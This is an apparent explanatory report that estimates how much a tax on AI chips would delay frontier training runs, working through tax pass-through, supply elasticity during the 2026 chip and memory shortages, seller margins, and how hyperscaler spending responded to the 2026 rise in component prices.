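# How much would a tax on AI chips delay frontier training runs?

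## What is a chip tax, and how could it delay a training run?

A chip tax is an excise on AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. A government collects it once per chip, from the manufacturer or importer. Excises raise prices, and people tend to buy less when prices rise, so a chip tax should leave AI companies with fewer accelerators than they would otherwise have. Training the largest models takes very large numbers of accelerators at once, so a company without enough may have to delay a planned training run. The length of the delay depends on how much of the tax sellers pass on to buyers, how much buyers cut their purchases, and how fast their computing power was already growing.

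### Accelerators, training runs and buyers

An AI chip, or accelerator, multiplies and adds large grids of numbers extremely fast, which is most of the computation in a modern AI model. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind. Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs).

A model acquires its abilities during training, when software runs through an enormous body of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers a little at a time. Researchers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Engineers calculate this by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the share of the time they are usefully busy, and the length of the run. In round numbers chosen for illustration, 100,000 AI chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and usefully busy 40 per cent of the time, would perform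 about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. A frontier training run is one whose compute is at or near the largest for any model at that date.

*Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) gives a rough split of who is building American data centres. It comes from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest computing facilities, account for about 60 per cent of the building and pay for it out of their own cash flow. Developers and specialist operators such as CoreWeave and Crusoe account for roughly another 30 per cent and rely on debt. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their compute from both groups, so a chip tax would reach them largely through the rent they pay.

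### Taxes on value and specific taxes

An ad valorem tax is a percentage of the price. A specific tax is a fixed amount per unit; most cigarette taxes, for example, are charged per pack. The choice between them matters more for chips than for cigarettes, because chips vary widely in computing power and improve quickly.

Suppose a new accelerator sells for $40,000 and an older, weaker one for $10,000. A 25 per cent tax on value adds $10,000 to the first price and $2,500 to the second, so their relative prices stay the same. A specific tax of $5,000 per chip adds 12.5 per cent to the price of the new accelerator and 50 per cent to the price of the old one, which encourages buyers to choose fewer, more powerful chips. A government could prevent that by taxing each unit of performance instead. But then the tax would rise as a percentage of the price, without any new legislation, as price-performance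 (the computing performance that one dollar of chips buys) improves. A one-dollar tax on performance that costs four dollars today is a 25 per cent tax. Once the same performance costs two dollars, the rate is 50 per cent.

### From the tax rate to the date of the run

The price elasticity of demand, written ε, is the percentage fall in the quantity bought for each 1 per cent rise in price. Suppose a tax raises the price of a pack of cigarettes from $10 to $11, and the smokers in a town go from buying 1,000 packs a week to buying 960. A 10 per cent rise in price has cut purchases by 4 per cent, so ε is 0.4. Economists call demand inelastic when ε is below 1, as it is here. The smokers' weekly spending rises from $10,000 to $10,560. If AI companies respond to prices as these smokers do, a chip tax will raise a good deal of money but delay training runs only a little.

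A chip tax affects the date of a training run through several steps, and the effect can shrink at each one. The chip seller may absorb part of the tax out of its own margin. The share that reaches the buyer as a higher price is the pass-through, which depends on ε and on the supply elasticity, η, the percentage by which producers raise output for each 1 per cent rise in the price they receive. Chip shortages complicate this step. Higher chip prices then raise the price of compute, but by a smaller percentage, because compute also requires buildings, power equipment and cooling. About 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centres goes on semiconductors, according to *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that CCIA helped to fund. A 25 per cent rise in the price of all those chips would therefore raise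 the cost of the whole facility by about 13.5 per cent. The price multiplier, m, which is the price of compute with the tax divided by its price without it, would then be roughly 1.135.

With the smokers' elasticity of 0.4, a company that faces a price 13.5 per cent higher would end up with about 5 per cent less compute than it had planned. Its compute is still growing, so it reaches the planned amount later. If its compute was doubling every year, making up the shortfall takes about a month, so in this example a 25 per cent tax delays the run by about a month. This is not a serious estimate, because the elasticity came from an imaginary town of smokers. The delay is uncertain because it depends on the elasticity, and a larger elasticity would make it considerably longer.

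A tax can also cause either a fixed delay or a growing one, depending on its design. Suppose a lab would train a model of a certain size in January 2028 without the tax and in April with it. If the lab's compute then grows at the old pace, every larger run also comes three months late. If its compute grows more slowly, the delay keeps increasing. A lab whose compute doubles every seven months instead of every six is one month behind after one doubling and ten months behind after ten.

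A three-month delay in compute may delay a capability, meaning something that a model can do, by a different length of time. Better algorithms let a lab get the same performance from fewer operations, so a smaller run may reach a given capability before the run of the original size takes place. Researchers account for this with effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. The research organisation METR measures capability with a time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

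From here on, "delay" means the extra time until a training run of a given size takes place, unless we say otherwise. We also assume that the tax falls on every buyer worldwide. A tax in one country could cause less delay, because companies could put their chips in another.

### The compute-tax debate of 2026

Public debate in 2026 has mostly been about a broader idea, the "compute tax", which covers almost any levy on computing power. It became a mainstream topic in the spring, when The Wall Street Journal devoted an article to it. According to Business Report's summary of that article, supporters want to offset job losses, slow automation and raise revenue, and those who have weighed in on versions of the idea include Andrew Yang, the former presidential candidate, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The economist Anton Korinek told the Journal that six months earlier the idea was heard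 only in very select circles. Simon Johnson, a Nobel laureate in economics, called it a "sensible policy lever to slow down automation."

Johnson's remark is about automation, the use of AI in workplaces, not about training larger models. A chip tax would affect both, since they use the same accelerators, but a supporter who wants to protect clerks and lorry drivers has no particular reason to care when the next frontier run takes place. Korinek is hardly an advocate of the tax. In a Brookings Institution paper on public finance in the age of AI, he and Lee Lockwood compared taxing computing resources to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, and he told the Journal that such a tax would raise only a little money.

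The same paper separates a tax on the stock of compute, such as GPUs and data centres, from a tax on the flow of what they produce, such as tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A chip tax is the first kind, and the chip's owner pays it once, however long the chip runs. A tax on the tokens that customers buy affects a training run only through the revenue that helps pay for it.

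Three critics who replied to the tax's supporters disagree about whether it would slow AI at all. The economist Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), grants that it would, because taxing something means you get less of it. He objects that compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and much else, and that standard results in public finance count against taxing inputs and capital. He adds that an American tax would push training runs to Canada or the Gulf states. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, also assumes in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* that more expensive computation means less investment in computing equipment, and it opposes the tax for that reason. Only the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, denies that a tax would slow AI overall. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a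 Mistake* argues that a tax would slow American adoption and send investment to places like Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, while AI worldwide advanced at much the same pace.

ITIF's denial rests entirely on relocation, so it has little force against a tax that every country collects. The critics' case against a worldwide tax is that slowing AI would be bad, which is a serious policy argument but doesn't show how long a delay would last. None of the three estimates the size of the slowdown. Albrecht does raise one relevant practical problem. He expects any legal definition of taxable compute to be either so narrow that companies avoid it by relabeling or so broad that it covers everything with a processor. A tax on chips at the factory or the border is less exposed to this problem than a tax on hours of computation, though the law must still define which chips count.

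Legislators have so far shown more interest in other AI taxes than in a chip tax. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported that progressive Democrats' plans in June ranged from token taxes to an excise on the energy that data centres use. In September, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described a bill that would also tax tokens. These proposals do not seem to include a bill for an excise on AI chips. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, does list a "computer equipment tax" and an "AI chip tariff or export fee". Ramzanali's stated reasons for taxing AI include revenue, fairness to communities near data centres, fewer layoffs and a check on corporate power, but not delaying frontier training.

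### American chip tariffs

The closest thing to a chip tax now in force is an American tariff with a different stated aim, which is to increase domestic chip manufacturing. On 14 January 2026 President Trump signed the White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, which put a 25 per cent ad valorem duty on certain advanced chips from the following day. He acted under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The duty mainly covers accelerators such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to Supply Chain Dive. *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026) explains that officials defined the covered chips by performance and memory bandwidth, which answers part of Albrecht's worry about definitions.

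The duty has barely affected frontier training because it exempts chips for use in American data centres. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, counts $143.2 billion of computer processing units imported in the first half of 2026 on which importers paid no meaningful duty. The exemption may depend on a review of the data-centre chip market that the Commerce Department was due to give the president by 1 July. The department had not published one by late August.

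That month Politico reported a much wider plan. According to The Free Press Journal's summary of the report, the new tariffs could cover finished hardware, including data-centre servers, laptops and games consoles. Companies could import a set volume of chips duty-free, and the allowance would grow with the manufacturing capacity they committed to build in the United States. On 2 September, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the policy "targeted" and said that companies producing in the United States would not pay (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026).

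CCIA has estimated how a 25 per cent tariff would affect construction if it applied to data centres. Computing equipment takes 78 per cent of data-centre spending and the United States imports about 80 per cent of that equipment, so the tariff amounts to a 15.6 per cent tax on building if buyers bear all of it. CCIA expects this to cause about a fifth of the construction planned for 2026 to 2030 to be cancelled, delayed past 2030 or moved abroad. The share is 10 per cent for hyperscalers and 40 per cent for developers that borrow. These shares are the judgement of a trade group whose members would pay the tariff, and CCIA supports them with an argument about developers' profit margins rather than data on how buyers reacted to past price changes. The total also includes projects that move abroad, which developers would have no reason to do under a worldwide tax. Still, the gap between the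 two groups is plausible, and buyers with plenty of cash should cut back less under any chip tax.

A chip tax's exemptions may matter more than its rate. CSIS analysed several tariff designs and concluded that one exempting companies with commitments to manufacture in the United States would add minimal cost to data centres, since Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all made such commitments. That tariff succeeds when companies avoid paying it by building factories, but a tax meant to delay training would work only if buyers couldn't avoid it.

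The administration had still not announced the wider chip tariffs as of 26 November 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*. Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips, had already secured preferential treatment under those tariffs. The separate tariffs that the administration proposed on 25 November against 14 economies exempt servers and chips, except for some imports from China, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*.

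Trump has also threatened to tax American companies for building AI data centres abroad, which critics describe as a way to avoid a national compute tax. On 20 November he said that technology companies that did so would face "a tremendous tax", according to The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies*. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his own officials. Combined with a domestic chip tax, such a penalty would make it more expensive for American companies to move their training runs abroad, though foreign companies could still buy chips untaxed.

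## How much of the tax would show up in the price of compute?

A government can choose which company pays a chip tax, but not how much of it is passed on to buyers. If Nvidia owed a tax on every accelerator, it could raise its prices to match, or keep them the same and earn less. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15 per cent of their revenue from AI chips sold to China. The Tax Policy Center, a research group in Washington, expected the levy to raise prices for Chinese buyers but did not estimate by how much. The increase depends on how readily buyers would purchase fewer chips if prices rose, compared with how readily producers would make fewer if they earned less on each one.

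### How buyers and sellers share a tax

The usual way to work this out assumes that demand and supply each have a constant elasticity. Let t be the tax rate, so that a buyer who pays p for a chip, tax included, leaves the seller with p/(1 + t). Suppose the tax multiplies the buyer's price by f. Buyers then multiply their purchases by f^(−ε). Producers, whose own price has changed by a factor of f/(1 + t), multiply their output by (f/(1 + t))^η. Purchases have to equal output, so

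f^(−ε) = (f/(1 + t))^η, which gives f = (1 + t)^(η/(η+ε)).

Substituting this value of f into the demand equation shows that the tax multiplies the number of chips sold by (1 + t)^(−εη/(ε+η)). For small taxes, the combined elasticity εη/(ε+η) is roughly the percentage fall in sales for each percentage point of tax.

If the elasticity of demand for chips (ε) is 0.5, a 10 per cent tax reduces purchases by about 5 per cent when producers can make any number of chips at the same unit cost. The elasticity of supply (η) is then infinite, and buyers pay the whole tax. If η is only 0.2, buyers pay 2.8 per cent more, sellers receive 6.6 per cent less, and purchases fall by about 1.4 per cent.

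| Supply elasticity (η) | Price buyers pay | Price sellers receive | Chips sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | +10% | no change | −4.7% |
| 2 | +7.9% | −1.9% | −3.7% |
| 0.5 | +4.9% | −4.7% | −2.4% |
| 0.2 | +2.8% | −6.6% | −1.4% |
| 0 | no change | −9.1% | no change |

The combined elasticity is always smaller than either ε or η. If one is 0.1 and the other is 5, the combined elasticity is 0.098, regardless of which is which. A 10 per cent tax then reduces sales by less than 1 per cent, whether buyers or factories barely respond. So a chip tax would cause little delay if chipmakers can't or won't change how much they produce, even if AI companies are sensitive to price.

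### Chip supply in 2026

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (May 2026) that chip production had overtaken electricity as the tightest limit on AI companies' growth. An accelerator needs a processor, which a factory cuts from a silicon wafer, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that feed the processor data quickly. TSMC makes roughly 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. Its 3-nanometre lines, which produce the newest Nvidia and Google accelerators, had been running near or above full capacity since late 2025. TSMC reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which helps Google make its chips.

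Memory was just as tight. Some prices for DRAM, the standard working memory in computers and the raw material of HBM, rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, and producers still couldn't meet demand, as we would expect in a market with a very low η. Supply was slow to respond mostly because new factories take so long to build. A new TSMC factory takes two to four years, and TSMC and the big memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, so output in 2026 reflected cautious decisions made years earlier. Long-term contracts tied up much of that output, and CNAS concluded that extra capacity was often "unavailable at any price".

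The outlook has worsened since then. In April TSMC's chief executive said that supply could not meet demand until 2027. By 15 October the company expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026, according to a Korean report on its results, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). Samsung has sold all of its 2027 output of HBM4, a recent generation of the memory, and expects shortages to continue into 2028, according to the Russian outlet CNews (*Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет*, 2026). SK Hynix, the other large Korean producer, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, which it blames on difficult manufacturing processes and the time needed to build new plants, in a statement quoted by TechRadar (*RAM 'demand exceeding supply to persist through 2030' warns SK Hynix*, 2026).

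Chipmakers have a motive to talk about shortages, because such talk supports their share prices and encourages customers to sign long contracts, so SK Hynix's claims need some care. The company described its memory as sold out through 2029, but said only that its settled long-term orders equalled at least half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to the Taiwanese news report *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (聯合新聞網, 2026). Its customers' behaviour is more convincing. Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory deals. Nvidia would have no reason to make those deals if it expected memory to be plentiful in 2028.

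Supply is capped in the sense that this year's prices can hardly change its path, but that path is rising. TSMC has about 25 construction projects under way. It has brought forward production at its second Arizona factory to the third quarter of 2027 and added another 3-nanometre factory in Taiwan that should start producing in the first half of 2028, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in its next fiscal year.

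However, total wafer capacity may be a misleading guide to the η of accelerators, because factories can switch between products. AI companies got much of their past growth by outbidding smartphone makers for TSMC's production slots, and memory makers have been moving capacity from ordinary DRAM to HBM. A tax that made accelerators less profitable than phone chips could reverse some of this shift, reducing accelerator output even if every factory stayed full. The size of the tax needed depends on the current profit on accelerators, which is very large.

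Over several years, factories can respond to prices. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, represents this by making new compute more expensive the faster it is added. Let x be the compute added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The last unit added costs (1 + ax)^(χ−1) times what it would at a very slow pace, where a sets how soon bottlenecks appear and χ sets how steeply costs then climb. The paper considers values of χ above 2, partly because chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to go from construction to production.

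If sellers charge that marginal cost, the supply elasticity η is (1 + ax)/((χ−1)ax). It is high when expansion is slow and falls towards 1/(χ−1) as expansion speeds up. With illustrative values of χ = 3 and ax = 2, η is 0.75. A 10 per cent tax would then raise the buyer's price by about 6 per cent and reduce purchases by about 3 per cent, again with ε at 0.5. So buyers may not bear the whole tax even when factories have time to respond, because a slower build-out relieves bottlenecks and lowers the pre-tax price. The curve in *GATE* has no hard ceiling, so it describes 2030 better than 2027.

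### A tax on chips in short supply

When supply is fixed, whose surplus the tax reduces depends on how sellers set prices during the shortage.

Suppose Nvidia charges $40,000 for an accelerator, and at that price buyers want exactly as many as it can make. If Nvidia added a 25 per cent tax to that price, some buyers would drop out and chips would go unsold. It would make more money by keeping the price at $40,000 including tax, of which it would receive $32,000. The government would then take $8,000 of Nvidia's profit on each chip, and AI companies would get as many chips as before.

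Now suppose that Nvidia charges $40,000 per chip but could sell every chip for $60,000, and turns customers away or makes them wait. With a 25 per cent tax, it can raise the price including tax to $50,000 and still sell everything. Buyers bear the whole tax, because they had been getting chips for less than they were willing to pay. A 50 per cent tax takes the price to $60,000. Nvidia has to absorb any tax above that, so with a 100 per cent tax buyers still pay $60,000 and Nvidia receives $30,000. Output doesn't change at any of these rates, even though the buyer's price rises by up to half.

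Evidence from late 2026 points towards rationing. CNAS reports that TSMC reserves capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. According to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, described demand in November as "far exceeding supply", which suggests that Nvidia was charging less than buyers would pay.

When chips are rationed, it is risky to infer a delay from a price increase. In the first section's example, a 13.5 per cent rise in the price of compute left a company with 5 per cent less of it. Under rationing, the price could rise by that much and the industry would still install every chip it had planned to. The higher price might change who gets them. CNAS expects well-funded AI companies to absorb higher prices while academic researchers drop out of the market. If a tax had the same effect, the companies that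 train the largest models might get slightly more chips. But they would have less money left for the following year's purchases, and over time a tax could discourage chipmakers from building new factories.

### Sellers' profits

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold, so a $40,000 accelerator with that margin costs Nvidia about $10,000. Some of that $10,000 is profit for suppliers such as TSMC and SK Hynix. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4 per cent in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, about 80 per cent of its revenue of 104.6 trillion won.

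Margins this large leave sellers plenty of room to absorb a tax. If Nvidia absorbed all of a 100 per cent tax, it would receive $20,000 for the $40,000 chip and still make about $10,000 before its other expenses. It would have little reason to give production slots back to smartphone makers, so a moderate tax probably wouldn't divert many wafers from accelerators in the short run.

A seller that can absorb a tax may still choose to pass it on. Once factories catch up with demand, Nvidia will have to weigh a higher price against lost sales. The formula above won't apply then, because it assumes that sellers take the market price as given. If buyers pay p, including a tax at rate t, a dominant seller with unit cost c earns p/(1 + t) − c on each chip, which equals (p − c(1 + t))/(1 + t). It therefore picks the same p as it would if there were no tax and its unit cost were c(1 + t). For the $40,000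 chip, a 100 per cent tax has the same effect on the price buyers pay as a rise in unit cost from $10,000 to $20,000.

How much of the tax the seller passes on depends heavily on the shape of the demand curve. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the seller maximizes profit by passing on half of the extra cost, which raises the price by $5,000, or 12.5 per cent. If demand has a constant elasticity, the seller keeps its price at four times its cost, and the price doubles to $80,000. Nobody knows the shape of the demand curve at prices that buyers have never faced, so we can't tell from a 75 per cent margin how much of the tax Nvidia would pass on.

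Nvidia's recent response to higher costs is more informative. According to Tom's Hardware, the company is absorbing higher component and manufacturing costs on orders it has already accepted. It expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent this quarter, then recover to between 72 and 73 per cent next fiscal year, helped by new prices. If the old price was $100, Nvidia's margins imply that costs rise from $25.20 to about $28.50. Raising the price by the same $3.30, to $103.30, would give a margin of 72.4 per cent, near the middle of the forecast for next fiscal year.

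That looks like full pass-through after a lag of some months. The evidence is weak, because the forecast ranges are wide enough that Nvidia could be passing on only about half, and because its product mix has changed with the launch of Vera Rubin. Still, the plan to raise prices while chips are scarce fits the view that Nvidia has been charging less than buyers would pay. Sellers might well treat a chip tax the same way, covering it on existing orders and passing most of it on to customers on new ones. Contracts that let the seller add new taxes to the bill would shorten the lag.

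Competition from chips that Nvidia doesn't sell could limit how much of the tax shows up in the price of compute. Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and pay manufacturing partners the production cost plus a margin, which is typically lower than Nvidia's, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A tax on a chip's value applies to the seller's profit as well as the production cost, so there is less to tax when Google procures a TPU.

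According to Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025, matching the peak performance of one H100, an older Nvidia chip that then sold for about $26,000, would have cost roughly $11,200 with Nvidia's GB300 and $4,400 with Google's TPU v6e. A 25 per cent tax would have added about $2,800 to the Nvidia cost and $1,100 to the Google cost. Performance on real work can differ a lot from these peak figures, but a tax on value would clearly widen Google's cost advantage in dollars. Nvidia might have to absorb part of the tax to keep customers who could use custom chips instead. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips, Kress avoided the question.

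A government could remove this advantage by taxing each chip on its performance or its estimated market value. That value has become easier to estimate because Google and Broadcom have started selling TPUs to outside customers.

### From the price of chips to the price of compute

Besides buildings, power equipment and cooling, a large cluster needs fast connections between chips, electricity, maintenance, software and specialist staff, as *GATE* points out. If chips account for a share s of the cost of compute, and a tax raises their price by a fraction r, then

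m = 1 + s × r.

When chips are 60 per cent of the cost of compute, a 100 per cent tax that is fully passed on multiplies the total cost by 1.6 (m = 1.6). A company that spent $60 million on chips and $40 million on everything else would now spend $120 million on chips and the same $40 million on the rest, raising its total from $100 million to $160 million.

The 60 per cent is an assumption, and published figures don't settle it because they measure different things. An Atlantic Council article from 2025 cites researchers at Epoch AI and Stanford who put accelerators and other server components together at about half of the cost of training and experiments. But that total includes the salaries of the staff who develop the model, which are not part of the price of compute. If salaries were $25 of every $100, server hardware would be $50 of the remaining $75, or two-thirds, and accelerators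 alone would be somewhat less.

Figures for data-centre construction give a similar range. CSIS put semiconductors at 54 per cent of the cost, and CCIA put all computing equipment at 78 per cent. Neither figure includes electricity, which would lower the share. But chips wear out or become obsolete faster than buildings, so they make up more of the yearly cost of running a data centre than of the cost of building it. *GATE* cites depreciation of about 30 per cent a year for computing hardware. Any share between 50 and 75 per cent seems defensible. If a 100 per cent tax were fully passed on, that would put m between 1.5 and 1.75.

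With the share at 60 per cent, the price multiplier comes out as follows.

| Tax rate | Buyers pay all of it | Buyers pay half | Sellers absorb it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.15 | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 1.60 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

These multipliers would be lower for a company that gets its chips near cost. Suppose an Nvidia customer spends $60 on chips and $40 on everything else for a given amount of compute. Google would spend about $24 on TPUs for the same compute, based on the peak-performance figures above. If its other costs were also $40, a 100 per cent tax that was fully passed on would raise its bill from $64 to $88, so m would be about 1.4.

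The other costs of compute also weaken buyers' response to a chip tax. Suppose companies need chips and everything else in fixed proportions, and their elasticity of demand for compute is 0.5. A fully passed-on 10 per cent chip tax raises the price of compute by 6 per cent, so they buy about 3 per cent less compute and 3 per cent fewer chips. Their elasticity of demand for chips is therefore only about 0.3. The 5 per cent fall in the earlier example assumed buyers who were more sensitive to the price of compute. An estimate of ε has to be applied to the price it was measured against, whether of chips or of compute, or the calculation will count the effect of the other costs twice or not at all.

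Labs that rent their compute might see a smaller increase than the table suggests, at least during the shortage. Rents depend on how much compute exists and how badly customers want it. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier, even though newer chips do more work per dollar, because the shortage let owners charge more. A tax on new chips would raise owners' costs, but it wouldn't raise rents unless it also reduced the number of chips or leases let owners pass on new taxes. Once factories can adjust production to prices, owners would buy fewer chips at the old rents, and rents would rise until buying chips was profitable again.

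## How do AI companies' purchases respond when compute gets dearer?

Nobody seems to have measured ε for a frontier lab directly. That would require compute prices to change for reasons unrelated to labs' demand, and data on what the labs then bought. The closest event is a jump in the price of memory and other components in 2026, which made data centres more expensive for every large buyer at about the same time. Economists have also estimated how customers respond to the price of AI tokens, and some modellers assume a value for ε. The values range from almost 0 to above 1, largely because they measure different things.

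### The 2026 component-price shock

The research firm TrendForce estimated that contract prices for DRAM memory rose about 95 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 and expected a further rise of 58 to 63 per cent in the second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). On 29 April Microsoft announced that its capex for calendar 2026 would reach $190 billion. Higher component prices accounted for $25 billion of that, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

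The same purchases would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so Microsoft expected to pay about 15 per cent more for them. The price of computing equipment alone probably rose by more. Microsoft (2026) said on its April earnings call that roughly two-thirds of the March quarter's capex went on short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. If that share held all year and the whole $25 billion increase came from such equipment, its price rose by about 25 per cent. A 25 per cent chip tax that sellers passed on in full would have a similar effect on a buyer, raising the price of compute by about 15 per cent.

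Gerut (2026) reported in *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* that Meta also raised its plan that day, from $115–135 billion to $125–145 billion. Meta blamed component prices, particularly for memory, and other data-centre costs. Amazon left its $200 billion plan unchanged in April and raised it later in the year. Melissa Otto, an analyst at S&P Global, told Gerut that the increases showed companies were willing to pay higher prices.

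Microsoft faced prices 15 per cent higher and apparently paid them, and Meta added $10 billion to its budget instead of buying less. These responses don't establish that ε is close to zero. Microsoft's $25 billion is only the part of its bill that came from higher prices. To calculate ε, we also need to know what Microsoft would have bought if prices hadn't risen, and it hasn't published that. Its announcement is consistent with any of the following.

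| What Microsoft would have spent at the old prices | Purchases lost to the price rise | Implied ε |
|---|---|---|
| $165 billion | none | 0 |
| $177 billion | 7% | 0.5 |
| $190 billion | 13% | 1 |

The company in the bottom row has a fixed budget. It spends $190 billion whatever happens to prices, so when they rise by 15 per cent it buys 13 per cent less. Its finance chief could still truthfully attribute $25 billion of the budget to higher component prices.

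On average, analysts had expected Microsoft to announce a budget of $152 billion, so the company probably let its budget grow when prices rose, which counts against an ε as high as 1. However, analysts' forecasts aren't the company's own plans, and some of the unexpected spending may have come from stronger demand.

Meta's case is more useful because it published spending plans before and after the shock. The midpoint of its range rose by 8 per cent. If higher prices explain all of that increase, Meta planned to buy as much equipment as before, and ε was zero provided that nothing else had changed. But AI companies' demand for compute was growing. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its own plan on the same day and talked about "unprecedented" demand. Suppose that by April Meta would have wanted 4 per cent more equipment at the old prices. Buying the same amount would then have been a cut of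 about 4 per cent in response to an 8 per cent price rise, and ε would be about 0.5.

The shock does make a very large short-run ε hard to believe. If ε were 2, a 15 per cent price rise would cut purchases by about a quarter. For purchases to stay level, the amount that companies wanted at the old prices would have had to rise by a third within a few months.

### Why buyers may have had little choice

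Large buyers in early 2026 had several reasons to keep buying that wouldn't apply under a lasting tax. Many had already promised the compute to customers. At the end of March, Microsoft's business customers had committed to $627 billion of future purchases, and Microsoft expected to recognise about a quarter of that as revenue within a year. Not all of these contracts are for AI, but a cloud company that stops buying servers may soon be unable to deliver what it has sold. Once those contracts expire, it can charge more for new ones or sell less.

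The shortage also hid any reduction in how much companies wanted to buy. Microsoft said in April that demand exceeded its available capacity, and it expected to be short of GPUs, CPUs and storage until at least the end of the year. A company in that position buys roughly what its suppliers can deliver. If Microsoft had wanted 20 per cent more than it could get, and the higher price had reduced the amount it wanted by 10 per cent, it would still have wanted more than it could get, so its purchases wouldn't have changed.

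Expectations of further price rises may even have encouraged some buyers to order more. On the April call Microsoft said that PC makers and distributors were building up inventories because memory prices were rising. Data-centre operators had the same incentive, since TrendForce was forecasting another large increase within months. A chip tax with a known start date could cause a similar rush beforehand. Once a tax is in place at a constant rate, though, buyers gain nothing by ordering early, so purchases made while prices were rising probably understate how much the tax would reduce buying.

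### The results since April

Microsoft's spending didn't fall in the following quarter, when a delayed response might have shown up. In April its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors to expect over $40 billion of capex in the June quarter, including roughly $5 billion from higher component prices. Microsoft (2026) reported $41 billion on its July call. Without the $5 billion, that is about 13 per cent more than the $31.9 billion it spent in the March quarter. Such comparisons are rough, because spending also varies with construction schedules and lease start dates.

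Microsoft did shrink its spending plan for the whole year, cutting its forecast to $175 billion by July (聯合新聞網, *微軟財報／Azure雲端強勁成長48% 自由現金流高於預估…盤後股價漲*, 2026). It then spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter, after telling investors to expect more than $50 billion (Martin, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, 2026). Hood now expects a total of about $170 billion (The Straits Times, *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business*, 2026).

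If component prices match what Microsoft expected in April, $170 billion will buy about 10 per cent less than the April plan. Microsoft already knew about the higher prices when it announced the $190 billion, so attributing that entire shortfall to them, which would give an ε of about 0.8, would be a mistake or at least a large overstatement. The company also has another explanation for the September quarter. Jonathan Neilson, its head of investor relations, said that some outside suppliers had delivered cloud capacity late and that Microsoft hadn't changed its overall spending plans, according to 聯合新聞網. The earlier cut from $190 billion to $175 billion is harder to interpret, because it could reflect late deliveries, a change in leasing, cheaper components than Microsoft had feared or a decision to buy fewer servers.

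Other results from October look more like inelastic demand. Microsoft's September-quarter capex, which included higher memory and storage costs, was 30 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Hood said that demand continued to exceed supply and that spending would rise further in the first half of 2027. Meta raised the bottom of its capex range to $135 billion even though its free cash flow had turned negative. Large buyers therefore kept expanding through about half a year of higher component prices, which is good evidence that a price rise of this size doesn't stop the build-out. But we can't tell from these results how much faster they would have expanded at the old prices.

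### H100 rents

The rise in H100 rental prices that CNAS found raises the same problem. Customers were renting more compute and paying more for it, which might suggest that they don't care about the price.

Suppose the amount of compute that customers rent doubles while rents rise by 20 per cent. If ε is 0.4, the amount customers wanted at the old rent must have grown 2.15-fold, and the higher rent discouraged a small part of it. If ε is 1.5, that amount must have grown 2.63-fold, and the higher rent discouraged more of it. Both cases result in the same rent and the same amount of compute, and demand for AI has grown so quickly that either is believable.

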